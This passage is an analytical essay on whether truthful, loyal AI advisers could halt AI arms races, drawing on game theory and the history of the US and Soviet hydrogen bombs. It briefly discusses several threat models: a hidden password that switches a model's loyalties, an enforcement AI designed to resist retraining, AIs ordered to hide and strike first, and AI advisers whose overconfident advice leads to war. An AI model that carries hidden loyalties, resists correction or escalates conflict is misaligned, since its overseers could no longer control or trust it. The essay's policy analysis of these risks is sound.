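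His main example was COVID-19. An AI adviser could have shown the president which official objections were holding up testing, and what the delay would do to his campaign. It could have told local officials in Wuhan that reporting the outbreak was the right thing to do, and given them a defense if their superiors looked for someone to blame. If voters could also consult an honest AI, a leader who went against its advice would look much worse when things went wrong.

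Shulman expects honest AI systems built by rivals to agree with each other, much as scientists of every religion accept plate tectonics. Each party or state could train a model to predict events accurately, then use tools that examine the model's internal workings to find out which claims it represents as true.

The blogger Peter McCluskey applied a similar hope to corrigible AI in *Corrigibility Scales to Value Alignment* (2026), which he labeled as speculation. He noted that a rival might distrust an AI that serves only one principal more than an AI that follows written principles. He found this effect hard to analyze, but expected the AI to reduce it by being persuasive and by showing that an arms race carries large risks. He called the need for hasty decisions "a harder issue," and hoped that if a race pushed AIs to act faster than people could supervise them, corrigible AIs would prioritize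 a worldwide agreement to slow down.

One reader objected that a principal can tell a corrigible AI not to be persuasive. Another pointed out that such an AI will still carry out a bad order if the principal insists. McCluskey replied that, with superhuman help, most people's instructions to an AI will come to match what they want. That may be true of leaders who are confused, but it is less reassuring about a leader who wants both to stay alive and to avoid losing to a rival, because those wishes can conflict however well the leader understands them.

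In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber describes how an agreement could come about. He imagines AI advisers that people trust, that deserve this trust because they reason well, and that can rely on each other's reasoning across borders. They would advise against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems, if and only if it was dangerous. Each government would know that its rivals were hearing much the same advice. Goldhaber compares this to the Cold War, when a stable peace required each side to understand its strategic situation. The advisers would also recommend hardware and institutions that let states check on one another. He insists that nobody should build them to favor a halt, because an adviser whose answer was fixed in advance would lose everyone's trust.

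Wei Dai, otherwise a critic of relying on aligned AI, sees some promise in this view. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai (2026) suggests that AIs with good enough strategic judgment might realize that building their own successors was too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. Dai prefers this to AIs that refuse the work on their own initiative, because companies could train the refusal away. A reader replied that plenty of people already have that judgment but lack the ability to coordinate the world.

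### How supporters can read the nuclear record

Someone who holds this view can accept the whole story of the Super but deny that it tests their claim. Truman's advisers disagreed with each other and lacked important facts, some of which an AI might have supplied. On this reading, nobody has yet seen how a leader responds to a clear warning from a source he trusts.

Supporters can also point out that the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. A participant in the 2021 discussion imagined an alternative history in which both sides used nuclear weapons whenever doing so would give them a temporary advantage, and annihilated each other in the 1950s. He argued that the many close calls that stopped short of war are evidence of a strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. But they could equally be evidence of luck, and there was only one Cold War to judge from.

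Fear of death seems to have kept the two governments' leaders from launching nuclear weapons, but it did not keep them from building thousands, which is the harder problem for this view. Supporters can reply that building AI may itself be deadly. Shulman and Armstrong noted that Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. Leaders therefore never had to weigh a decisive weapon against a serious chance that developing it would end the world. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that we can learn relatively little from the nuclear record about how leaders would make that choice.

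So a lot depends on the probability in the forecast. A leader who hears that a project has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone is in a position much like that of a leader deciding whether to launch a nuclear war, and the Cold War gives some reason to expect restraint. If the honest estimate is 5 percent and the rival seems likely to go ahead anyway, the leader's position looks more like Truman's.

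### What the optimistic view assumes

Even if the AI is honest and loyal, Shulman and the others rely on several further assumptions:

1. AI advisers can make calibrated forecasts of where a race will lead.
2. Leaders believe the forecasts, and expect their rivals to believe them too.
3. Only a few governments and companies have to agree.
4. The advice comes early enough for them to act on it.

Forecasting a race is harder than forecasting most things. Shulman explained that an AI can practice on the separate lives of a million workers, but that the world economy has only one history. Training a model on one large event also reveals clues about others. He expects AI to do much better than today's human forecasters on such questions, though it could not master them by playing millions of games, as it can with Go. Developers could also make the forecasts less reliable. Goldhaber warns in *Good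 AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their models have about AI development.

Trust between rivals is hardest when one state is clearly ahead. Shulman said that the state that is behind cannot fully check the leading state's AI, and that the leading state will not want to hand it over because the AI is much of its bargaining power. A model could also have a hidden password that switches its loyalties. As a partial remedy, he suggested that the weaker state use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger state's AI under rules that make lies hard to sustain.

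Goldhaber worries that some groups will listen to cautious models while others race ahead. He says this would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, or assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. Accurate information can also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first.

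The number of actors is still small. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, but sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions why coordination should be so hard when four of the people in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. It is encouraging that so few people would have to agree, but the fact that they are racing despite their own warnings counts against the view that a believed warning would be enough. Shulman added that his argument could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the leading powers could block them.

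This view may be weakest on timing. Shulman expects the political will to slow down to grow as AI shows spectacular abilities, but he also expects progress to be fastest then, and it could matter enormously whether governments have two years or two months. He thinks the best outcome might be an international deal to control the pace. The next best is a race between large blocs in which the leader can take six months or a year to work on safety, and the worst might be a very close race between companies.

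In 2021 he had also said that the more important coordination problems seem to come earlier, between humans, while the AI is still in development. If so, the most capable advisers will arrive after some of the decisions they could have improved. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore calls for people to start building AI tools for forming accurate beliefs, making deals and advising on decisions, so that these tools are widely used before the intelligence explosion begins. Goldhaber fears that trustworthy advisers will take much longer to build than ones that are merely smarter.

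## The view that loyal AI leaves races in place or speeds them up

Goldhaber's fear about timing depends on which abilities AI gains first. Wei Dai built a thought experiment about nuclear weapons around a similar fear. This concern is one of four separate arguments against relying on loyal AI to stop a race. In the second, Andrew Critch worries about competition between the people giving the orders. Third, other writers point out that an obedient AI is only as wise as the person it obeys. Fourth, the researcher Jesse Clifton fears that leaders will trust AI advice that is sincere but wrong.

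### A loyal AI that is mostly good at weapons

Dai imagines a world where nobody has invented nuclear weapons yet. Someone creates an AI that is aligned with its user, very good at developing nuclear weapons, and only a little better than humans at everything else. More than one nation gets access to it. Everyone would prefer that nobody developed the weapons, but each nation now has a fast way to get them and hardly any extra help with diplomacy or inspection. The weapons therefore arrive sooner without the means of controlling them arriving any sooner, even though no AI lies or disobeys.

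This view draws on the idea of *differential progress*, which holds that the order in which inventions arrive can matter as much as the overall speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Other writers extended the idea to philosophical insights and political institutions. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* applies it to AI, arguing that restraining an arms race would give the parties more time to compromise on how to shape the technology. All of them could expect to gain, because developers in a hurry are less likely to add safeguards. Sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones is hard, since many have both peaceful and military uses and a later invention can make a harmless one dangerous.

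Developers might try to avoid the problem by choosing a method that gives the AI more balanced skills. Another participant asked Dai whether a corrigible AI would soon pick up the missing skills anyway, to serve its user better. Dai agreed that this was an issue, and suggested first creating an aligned AI that is especially good at coordinating with other AIs. Before anyone built the weapons specialist, these AIs could agree not to develop nuclear weapons. But Dai wondered whether the user of a corrigible AI could always override such an agreement. If all else failed, Dai thought the only way out might be to stop developing AI.

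A fully corrigible AI would have to let its user override the agreement. It could warn a government that breaking a treaty was foolish and that the other side would find out, but if the government insisted, it would help. One commenter on a related post pointed to the AI 2027 scenario, in which American and Chinese systems jointly design a third AI to enforce a treaty. That AI must uphold the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. This would deal with Dai's problem, but only because neither government could correct the third AI on this point. Each would have to give up in advance some of the control that made a loyal AI attractive.

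Christiano didn't expect alignment to solve all of this either. In another exchange, he guessed that the most serious AI problems apart from alignment would be that AI gives people access to destructive physical technologies without a matching improvement in coordination, and that it gives them access to more AI, which existing alignment techniques might not cover. He related both to the more general possibility that AI's advantage over humans will be greatest at tasks with rapid feedback. A weapons designer can run a test and learn almost at once whether a design works, while a diplomat may wait decades to learn whether a treaty holds and will never see what would have happened without it.

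A critic of Shulman's 2024 interview similarly argued that training an AI to manipulate people may be easier than training one to make honest predictions that also persuade policymakers. The critic added that AI advisers might not understand long chains of cause and effect well enough to recommend good regulations before it was too late.

If uneven skills are the problem, governments could try to even them out. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities and encouraging the most helpful ones, instead of a blanket ban. One reason is that human intellectual abilities will not speed up much compared with AI and the technologies it produces.

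Dai's argument is much weaker if AI becomes as good at negotiation and inspection as it is at weapons. Shulman's case for truthful advisers assumes AI that already forecasts far better than human experts, so he and Dai may be describing different times. But even if negotiation and inspection lagged behind weapons for only a few years, the damage could be permanent, because the weapons and the knowledge of how to build them would remain.

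### Boards that stop checking in

Critch's argument doesn't depend on the AI's skills being uneven. In the 2021 discussion with Shulman and Christiano, he explained why boards would tell loyal AIs to stop checking in. Meetings slow the company down, but a board that skips them gives up corrections that keep the AI closer to what it wants. In his scenario, each board wishes the others would stop skipping meetings, but neither the boards nor their AIs can reach a deal, partly because of antitrust law. The companies cooperate well on simple goals, such as production, but badly on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. The boards gradually lose control through decisions that each of them approved.

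*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if someone else takes the lead, and anyone who gets distracted hurries to rejoin it. Persuading everyone to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave. Critch likewise thinks that fixing one AI or shutting down one company may not be enough. In one version of his story, countries come under the same pressure. Some relax their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose influence.

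Critch argued that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect is dangerous. He compared multiplying 1 by itself a million times, which still gives 1, with doing the same to 0.9999, which gives practically zero. The comparison works if small errors build up uncorrected, but the meetings existed to correct them. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but answered that the AIs in the story were still very misaligned because they knew of a better course and didn't take it. Another participant suspected that the two men were picturing different meetings. If a small team could do the checking in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned initially, as Critch supposed, but if checking took a large share of the effort that had gone into training the AI, Christiano's description fitted better.

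In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when AIs that are trying to do what their overseers want could still fight in a way the overseers would have rejected on reflection. On their account, this happens only if consulting the overseers fails to prevent the conflict and the AIs either lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their overseers want from it. A state that skips consultations to keep up with a rival gives up one of the two protections against such a conflict.

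Shulman expected governments to step in before competition went that far. Critch answered with a story in which each group has AI that serves it loyally. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values, but a group within A comes to care more about efficiency. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it, yet it makes A more productive, and B eventually feels threatened. By then A's leaders can no longer control the group, so B lets a similar one grow.

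Christiano asked why the efficient group would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest most of what they have. Critch thought they would often find it easiest to invest in the efficient group or copy its methods, which would spread its influence. Christiano replied that this didn't explain how the group got ahead. That question matters less in a military race, where a short lead may be enough, but Critch's story is about small advantages that add up slowly, so he needed a better answer.

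Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that this century two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology and its safety until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world. He said both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists could discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing for regulation. These are personal betting odds, not estimates derived from a model. They are compatible with Shulman's view that the United States and China might wreck the world but likely wouldn't, since someone can give an event a 10 percent chance and still think it unlikely.

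Critch and Shulman disagreed about what researchers should do. Critch wanted more of them to work on bargaining and cooperation between AI-assisted companies and countries. Shulman doubted that such technical work would help much, because aligned AIs could do it once they were smart enough.

### An AI no wiser than its principal

Seth Herd, who writes about how to align AI, thinks researchers may well succeed in building AIs that follow their users' orders. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he worries about the consequences. He expects the people in charge of AI projects to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, or AI with broad human-level abilities or better) that takes orders from them, because they like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. This also seems easier to him than building AGI with good values of its own.

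The first group to have such an AI could try to stop everyone else from building one, which is known as a *pivotal act*. Herd thinks this would be hard if AI improved gradually. The group would have to do something like hack rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, and the attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war. Its leaders might also lack the nerve. If nobody acts, more and more people will control AIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, one of them may order an AI to hide, build its own factories, grow more capable and attack first. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players.

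The nuclear standoff, with its agreements against the spread of weapons, seemed fairly similar to him. He noted that the world has survived it so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. His comparison suggests that the number of principals matters a great deal, since good advice to eight of them may not help if the ninth wants to strike. Herd also quotes Eli Tyre, who reached similar conclusions by arguing that the need for a pivotal act depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker or the more intelligent side has the advantage, and the second is that preparations can be cheap or quiet. Tyre finds these assumptions very reasonable, but a state that could spot a hidden factory early would be in a much better position.

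After readers responded, Herd changed part of his forecast. He now expected the first group or groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky, because the alternative was so obviously bad. He thought a few very powerful AIs controlled by governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that no human had thought of. He hoped the first people to talk with a superhuman AI would grasp the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments. Like Shulman, he was therefore relying on people to respond to good advice in much this way, but he was less confident that they would.

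A reader of McCluskey's post on corrigible AI objected more bluntly that the AI would act no more wisely or morally than its principal. The reader estimated that 2 to 4 percent of principals are sociopaths, perhaps more among technology bosses and authoritarian rulers. The reader warned that one unwise principal could become a dictator, or several could fight each other with superintelligent help, and asked which current head of state or AI company chief anyone would trust with such a system.

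A defender of the approach replied that it was not meant for general use. The defender said it would succeed with a trustworthy principal, and that finding one was a very difficult but ordinary human problem. When pressed for a name, the defender chose Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's AI models. That may be a fair answer for a single project, but it doesn't help much with a race, because rival states would not let an outsider choose their leaders.

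The objection can also be overstated. Leaders often choose badly because they are misinformed, and a truthful AI could help them even if its judgment about goals were no better than theirs. The AI's obedience is a problem when the leader knows the risks and wants the weapon anyway.

### Confident advice that starts a war

Leaders could also make a terrible choice because they trusted advice that was sincere but wrong. In an exchange with Shulman, included in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Clifton described a war that begins when AIs sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats.

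In a story Clifton adapted from Critch's post, two countries watch each other's arsenals, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's warning system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Critch told the story once with automatic retaliation and once with people in charge, to show that answering threats with threats was dangerous either way.

In Clifton's version, the AIs hide nothing from their leaders. They tell them which threats they have committed to, and convince them that these commitments won't lead to catastrophe. Even if the leaders have time to step in once the war starts, they may decide their best chance is to leave the AIs in charge. Neither side can be sure how determined the other is, so the AIs fight on until humanity dies out or civilization collapses beyond recovery. At every step, people and AIs think they are doing what is best for their own side.

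Shulman answered that AIs this powerful should forecast the danger well. He allowed that bargaining might still fail and destroy both sides, but he thought that on average the result shouldn't be a surprise.

Clifton was less sure that leaders could tell how competent their AIs were, especially if competition pushed them to deploy the systems before testing them properly. If leaders did judge well, he thought, that might be only because researchers had already built realistic simulations and other tools for studying how AIs handle conflict. He also doubted that being able to take back control would be enough, because once a war had begun, leaders might fear that intervening would put them at a decisive disadvantage.

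Shulman's answer works if the AI's forecasts are good, but Clifton questions whether they would be. An overconfident AI will also be overconfident about its own plan. Leaders could check its past forecasts on other subjects, but they have no record of nuclear wars between AI-assisted states with which to test its forecasts about such wars.

### What Truman's decision can illustrate

Truman's decision on the Super fits the argument about obedience best. Lilienthal told the president of his regret, lost the argument, and that afternoon passed on the order to keep silent and urged the GAC's members not to resign. An equally obedient AI would also have left the decision to Truman. But this doesn't show that Truman chose unwisely, since other loyal advisers wanted the bomb. It is also weak evidence about the surprise attack by one of many players that Herd describes, because there were two main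 rivals and neither attacked.

Critch's account fits Truman's decision in part. Truman acted before his staff had finished their work, and Soviet ability to build a Super was a central reason for going ahead. But much of the hurry came from Congress and the newspapers, and Truman made the decision himself instead of handing it to an adviser. His government never asked Moscow about mutual restraint, so we can't learn from the American records whether each side wished the other would stop. A single decision also can't show a gradual loss of control over many years.

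Truman's decision can't illustrate Dai's thought experiment. He had no new adviser who made weapons much easier to build while leaving diplomacy as hard as before, and the physicists didn't yet have a workable design. Many of the people involved wanted the United States to have the Super, whereas Dai assumes everyone would prefer a world without the weapons. The GAC could estimate the odds of building a Super within five years, but nobody worked out for Truman how a pledge without inspectors might work. That looks a little like Dai's imbalance, although officials could have studied the pledge and didn't.

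Clifton's scenario doesn't fit either, because Truman kept control and no nuclear war followed. The nearest example of sincere overconfidence is the CIA's forecast that the Soviets would have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953, almost four years after they actually tested one.

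## What an adviser can change in a race, and what it cannot

Shulman expects truthful warnings to keep leaders from racing, while his critics expect many leaders to race anyway. Each could be right about different races. A lot depends on what a leader would gain by racing while the rival holds back, and a simple game shows why.

### One number separates two games

Two states each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each number measures how good a result is for the state choosing, and the same numbers apply to its rival.

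| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in an assurance game, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

Both states would rather hold back together, for 4 each, than race together, for 2 each.

In the assurance game, suppose a leader believes the rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3. A leader who puts the chance at 60 percent will race, even though both sides would prefer that neither did.

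If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 3p + 2 on average, where p is the probability that the rival holds back. That is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever the value of p. Even a leader who is certain that the rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

### What advice does to the numbers

Truthful reassurance raises p, the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back. In the assurance game, raising p from 60 to 70 percent changes the leader's best choice, but in the prisoner's dilemma the leader does better to race however high p is. An honest adviser can also lower p by reporting that the rival is already racing, in which case the leader does better to race in either game.

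Good evidence of a rival's intentions is hard to get. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two main difficulties they see are that a state's behavior today may reveal little about what it would do with far more power, and that its intentions can change when new leaders take office or current ones change their minds. They want to prevent an attack on the United States, but a promise not to race has the same weakness, because even a perfect adviser can only report what the rival's leaders want now. Patell and Guest add that rivals will probably be unsure whether AI can bring such power at all, so partial reassurance may be enough. Partial reassurance can also be enough in the assurance game, where a leader needs to be only two-thirds sure that the rival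 will hold back.

An adviser could also help a state detect a rival's racing early enough to respond. Suppose this raises the payoff for holding back against a racing rival from 0 to 1.5. Holding back is then worth 2.5p + 1.5, and the threshold in the assurance game falls from 2/3 to 1/3. This isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still has a payoff of 5. Detection has to lower that payoff too, for instance because a state knows that if it breaks away, its rival will soon notice and catch up. If the payoff falls to 3, the threshold is again 1/3. If it falls only to 4, a leader would have to be certain that the rival will hold back. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar test to AI agreements to find the kind under which defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning.

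A loyal AI will also help its government race. If its help adds 1 to the payoff from racing in every case, the expected payoff from racing in the assurance game is p + 3, and the confidence a leader needs to justify restraint rises from 2/3 to 1. Early detection can't lower that threshold, because racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint. The same AI might raise a leader's confidence that the rival will show restraint from 60 to 95 percent, well above the old threshold, and the leader would still do better to race. This is a simple example of Dai's worry about uneven skills.

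### Knowing how strong the rival is

In these games, p is a belief about what the rival will do. Formal models of technology races have mostly dealt with what players know about how capable the rival is.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that accurate information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At its maximum of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

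They looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | 5/12 |

A team that knows only its own strength cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's strength is public, the leading team cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But openness can be safer than secrecy if enmity between the teams is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

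Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and find that openness is often safer than secrecy because rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less. Openness becomes dangerous again when small leads are decisive. In their main example, where enmity is high, this happens roughly when giving up a tenth of full safety raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to 65 percent.

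Accurate intelligence about a rival's progress would calm some races and intensify others. But somebody always builds the technology in both models, so we can't use them to judge whether advice could lead to a halt.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait before deploying a technology. Both gain knowledge of it over time, partly by luck, and each can see how much the other has gained. In each period, they choose whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. At a given level of knowledge, using a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. Each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

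Greater enmity never makes the race safer. The state that is behind acts according to enmity and its chances of winning. If it dreads losing and its existing technology has a fair chance of winning, it gambles, and the world becomes safer if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits, and the danger can grow as it closes the gap.

The model also shows that making a powerful version somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because it can persuade states to deploy a version they would otherwise have left alone. A loyal AI that found a partial safety fix for its government might have this effect, though a large enough improvement lowers the risk. For some values in the model, states avoid the riskier versions only if they expect the rival to do so too, much as in the assurance game. Stafford and colleagues focus on the safest equilibrium, so the states they describe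 may coordinate better than real ones would.

An adviser might also find a better bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the other state gives up one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both then have reason to keep the pact without anyone enforcing it.

### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI competition between countries as a race. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. This result depends largely on the formula having no term for a disaster that hits both countries.

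*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does include the risks. In its basic model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them is sure to build AGI. When being first is worth more than the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The researchers think the incentives will favor speed until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the danger, meaning each side knows of it and knows that the other does too. AI advisers might help with that, as Goldhaber hopes.

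*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, disputes that label. In this model the two sides can also agree to build nothing, which leaves both at 0. Winning safely is worth W, and losing control of the AI is worth −D to each side, whoever built it. If the chance of losing control is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. That falls below 0 once q is greater than W/(W + D), and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The threshold is 50 percent if D equals W, 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W.

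This is the best formal support for Shulman's view. A leader who thinks the risk is 2 percent and learns from a trusted adviser that it is 20 percent may then be playing a different game, even though the leader's aims haven't changed. But the leader still has to trust the rival. Hunter Ash, whom the teacher criticizes, argues that deterrence can't work as it does with nuclear weapons because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that held back would have no way to retaliate. The teacher answers that how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the point at which the game changes.

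That is correct, but how bad it is to lose does affect how much trust a leader needs. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and its probability is 20 percent. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, the teacher's payoffs imply that a leader should hold back when at least 44 percent sure that the rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, the figure is 71 percent.

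One reader objected that winning might be worth far more to the people in charge than the teacher supposed, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. The teacher doubted that government leaders think this way, but agreed that the heads of AI companies might. The reader expected leaders to start taking life extension and extinction seriously at about the same time. If so, honest advice could raise both W and D.

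Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' own premises and reach a conclusion close to the teacher's. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race risks war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, as in the assurance game.

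In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that the same race can fall on either side of the dispute, depending on how harmful a catastrophe would be. They assume that an AI built in a race has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and consider two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each does best to pause whatever the other does. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. The model assumes that the harm is a known figure, the same for both states. Leaders will act on their own estimates, which may differ and which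 advisers could change.

Some writers doubt the value of winning the race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the supposed AI race with China is neither a race nor worth running. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. He doubts that it could soon build AI that would let it dominate China. If he is right, an adviser who explained this could lower the gain from racing alone from 5 to below 4.

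Whether a race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on the leaders. Those who put survival first and think catastrophe is reasonably likely are probably in an assurance game, where advice about the rival can be decisive. Leaders who think the risk is tiny are in a prisoner's dilemma that a truthful forecast of the risk might end. Truthful advice alone will not stop leaders who know the risk and still value superiority more.

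### Three questions for the historical record

No archive records a leader's payoffs, but historians can look for evidence about three things that matter in these games.

If Stalin would have built a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did, an honest adviser would have had to tell Truman that the probability of Soviet restraint, p, was low, and American restraint would have been a mistake in either game.

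Were beliefs about the rival wrong? Leaders who race because they overestimate a rival's progress or hostility might stop if they had better information.

Leaders could, in theory, understand the danger of nuclear weapons and still build them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

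*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence from people as well. Participants played a repeated game in pairs. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player ahead faster, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. Increasing the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had a similar effect. These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the planned hypotheses failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is a poor guide to how leaders would treat a danger to everyone.

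A leader's decision to build despite understanding the danger is evidence against relying on truthful advice only if we also know what the leader expected the rival to do. A leader who was sure the rival would race would have built in either game.

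## Whether the United States could safely have held back

People who cite the Super as a warning usually assume that the scientists who opposed it were right. On a third view, Truman was right to go ahead because Stalin would have built the bomb anyway. If so, his decision doesn't show a leader racing against good advice, because the advisers who wanted the weapon were right. Much of the support for this view comes from Russian sources that became available around the end of the Cold War.

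### What Moscow was already doing

Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb well before Truman's announcement in January 1950. Yakov Zel'dovich had led a team of theorists since 1946, and Igor Tamm had led another, which included Andrei Sakharov, since 1948. German Goncharov describes their two designs in *The Race Accelerates* (1996). In the Tube, which resembled the American Super, a fission bomb would ignite a charge of deuterium and the reaction would spread through it. The Layer Cake was a sphere with layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core, and chemical explosives on the outside to squeeze it.

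The Special Committee that ran the Soviet atomic project discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's announcement. On February 26 the Council of Ministers ordered work on both designs and the production of tritium. Its first priority was a Layer Cake weighing up to five tons with a yield of one megaton, about fifty times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The Council wanted a test of a preliminary model in June 1952 and the full-scale bomb in 1954.

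These dates leave it unclear who was reacting to whom. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) traces the high-priority effort to the success of the first Soviet fission test in August 1949. But the formal order came after Truman's announcement, which could have prompted the committee's meeting. The two teams' earlier work shows that Moscow wanted to explore the weapon anyway, but not how fast the Soviets would have gone if Truman had said no.

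The Soviet designers wanted more than better fission bombs. In July 1950 their scientific council heard that they could fairly quickly build a fission bomb with a yield of several hundred kilotons (a kiloton is equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT). The council decided that such a bomb could not replace the hydrogen bomb, which promised virtually unlimited energy. The designers finished developing the big fission bomb in 1953 but never tested it.

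Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin or Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who oversaw the project. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on either way. Sakharov knew the program from inside, but in 1950 he was a young physicist and not one of Stalin's advisers.

The historian David Holloway came to a similar view in *Stalin and the Bomb*, that Stalin himself makes it hard to imagine a different course for the postwar years. McGeorge Bundy, writing in The New York Review of Books before the archives opened, had also found no sign that the Soviets hesitated.

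All this is strong evidence against the hope of the GAC's majority that Moscow might follow an American example. It is weaker evidence about how Stalin would have answered a proposal that both countries stop, because neither government ever made one to the other.

### York's case that waiting was safe

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, assumed for the sake of argument that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he asked how much harm this would have done. He began with the tests the two countries actually carried out. The Soviet yields below come from a more recent paper, Wellerstein and Geist's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017).

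| Test | Date | Yield | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike (US) | November 1, 1952 | 10 megatons | Two stages, liquid deuterium, about 80 tons |
| King (US) | November 1952 | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| Layer Cake (USSR) | August 12, 1953 | 400 kilotons | One stage, about 4.5 tons |
| Bravo (US) | March 1, 1954 | 15 megatons | Two stages, solid fuel, light enough for aircraft |
| RDS-37 (USSR) | November 22, 1955 | 1.6 megatons | Two stages, dropped from an aircraft |

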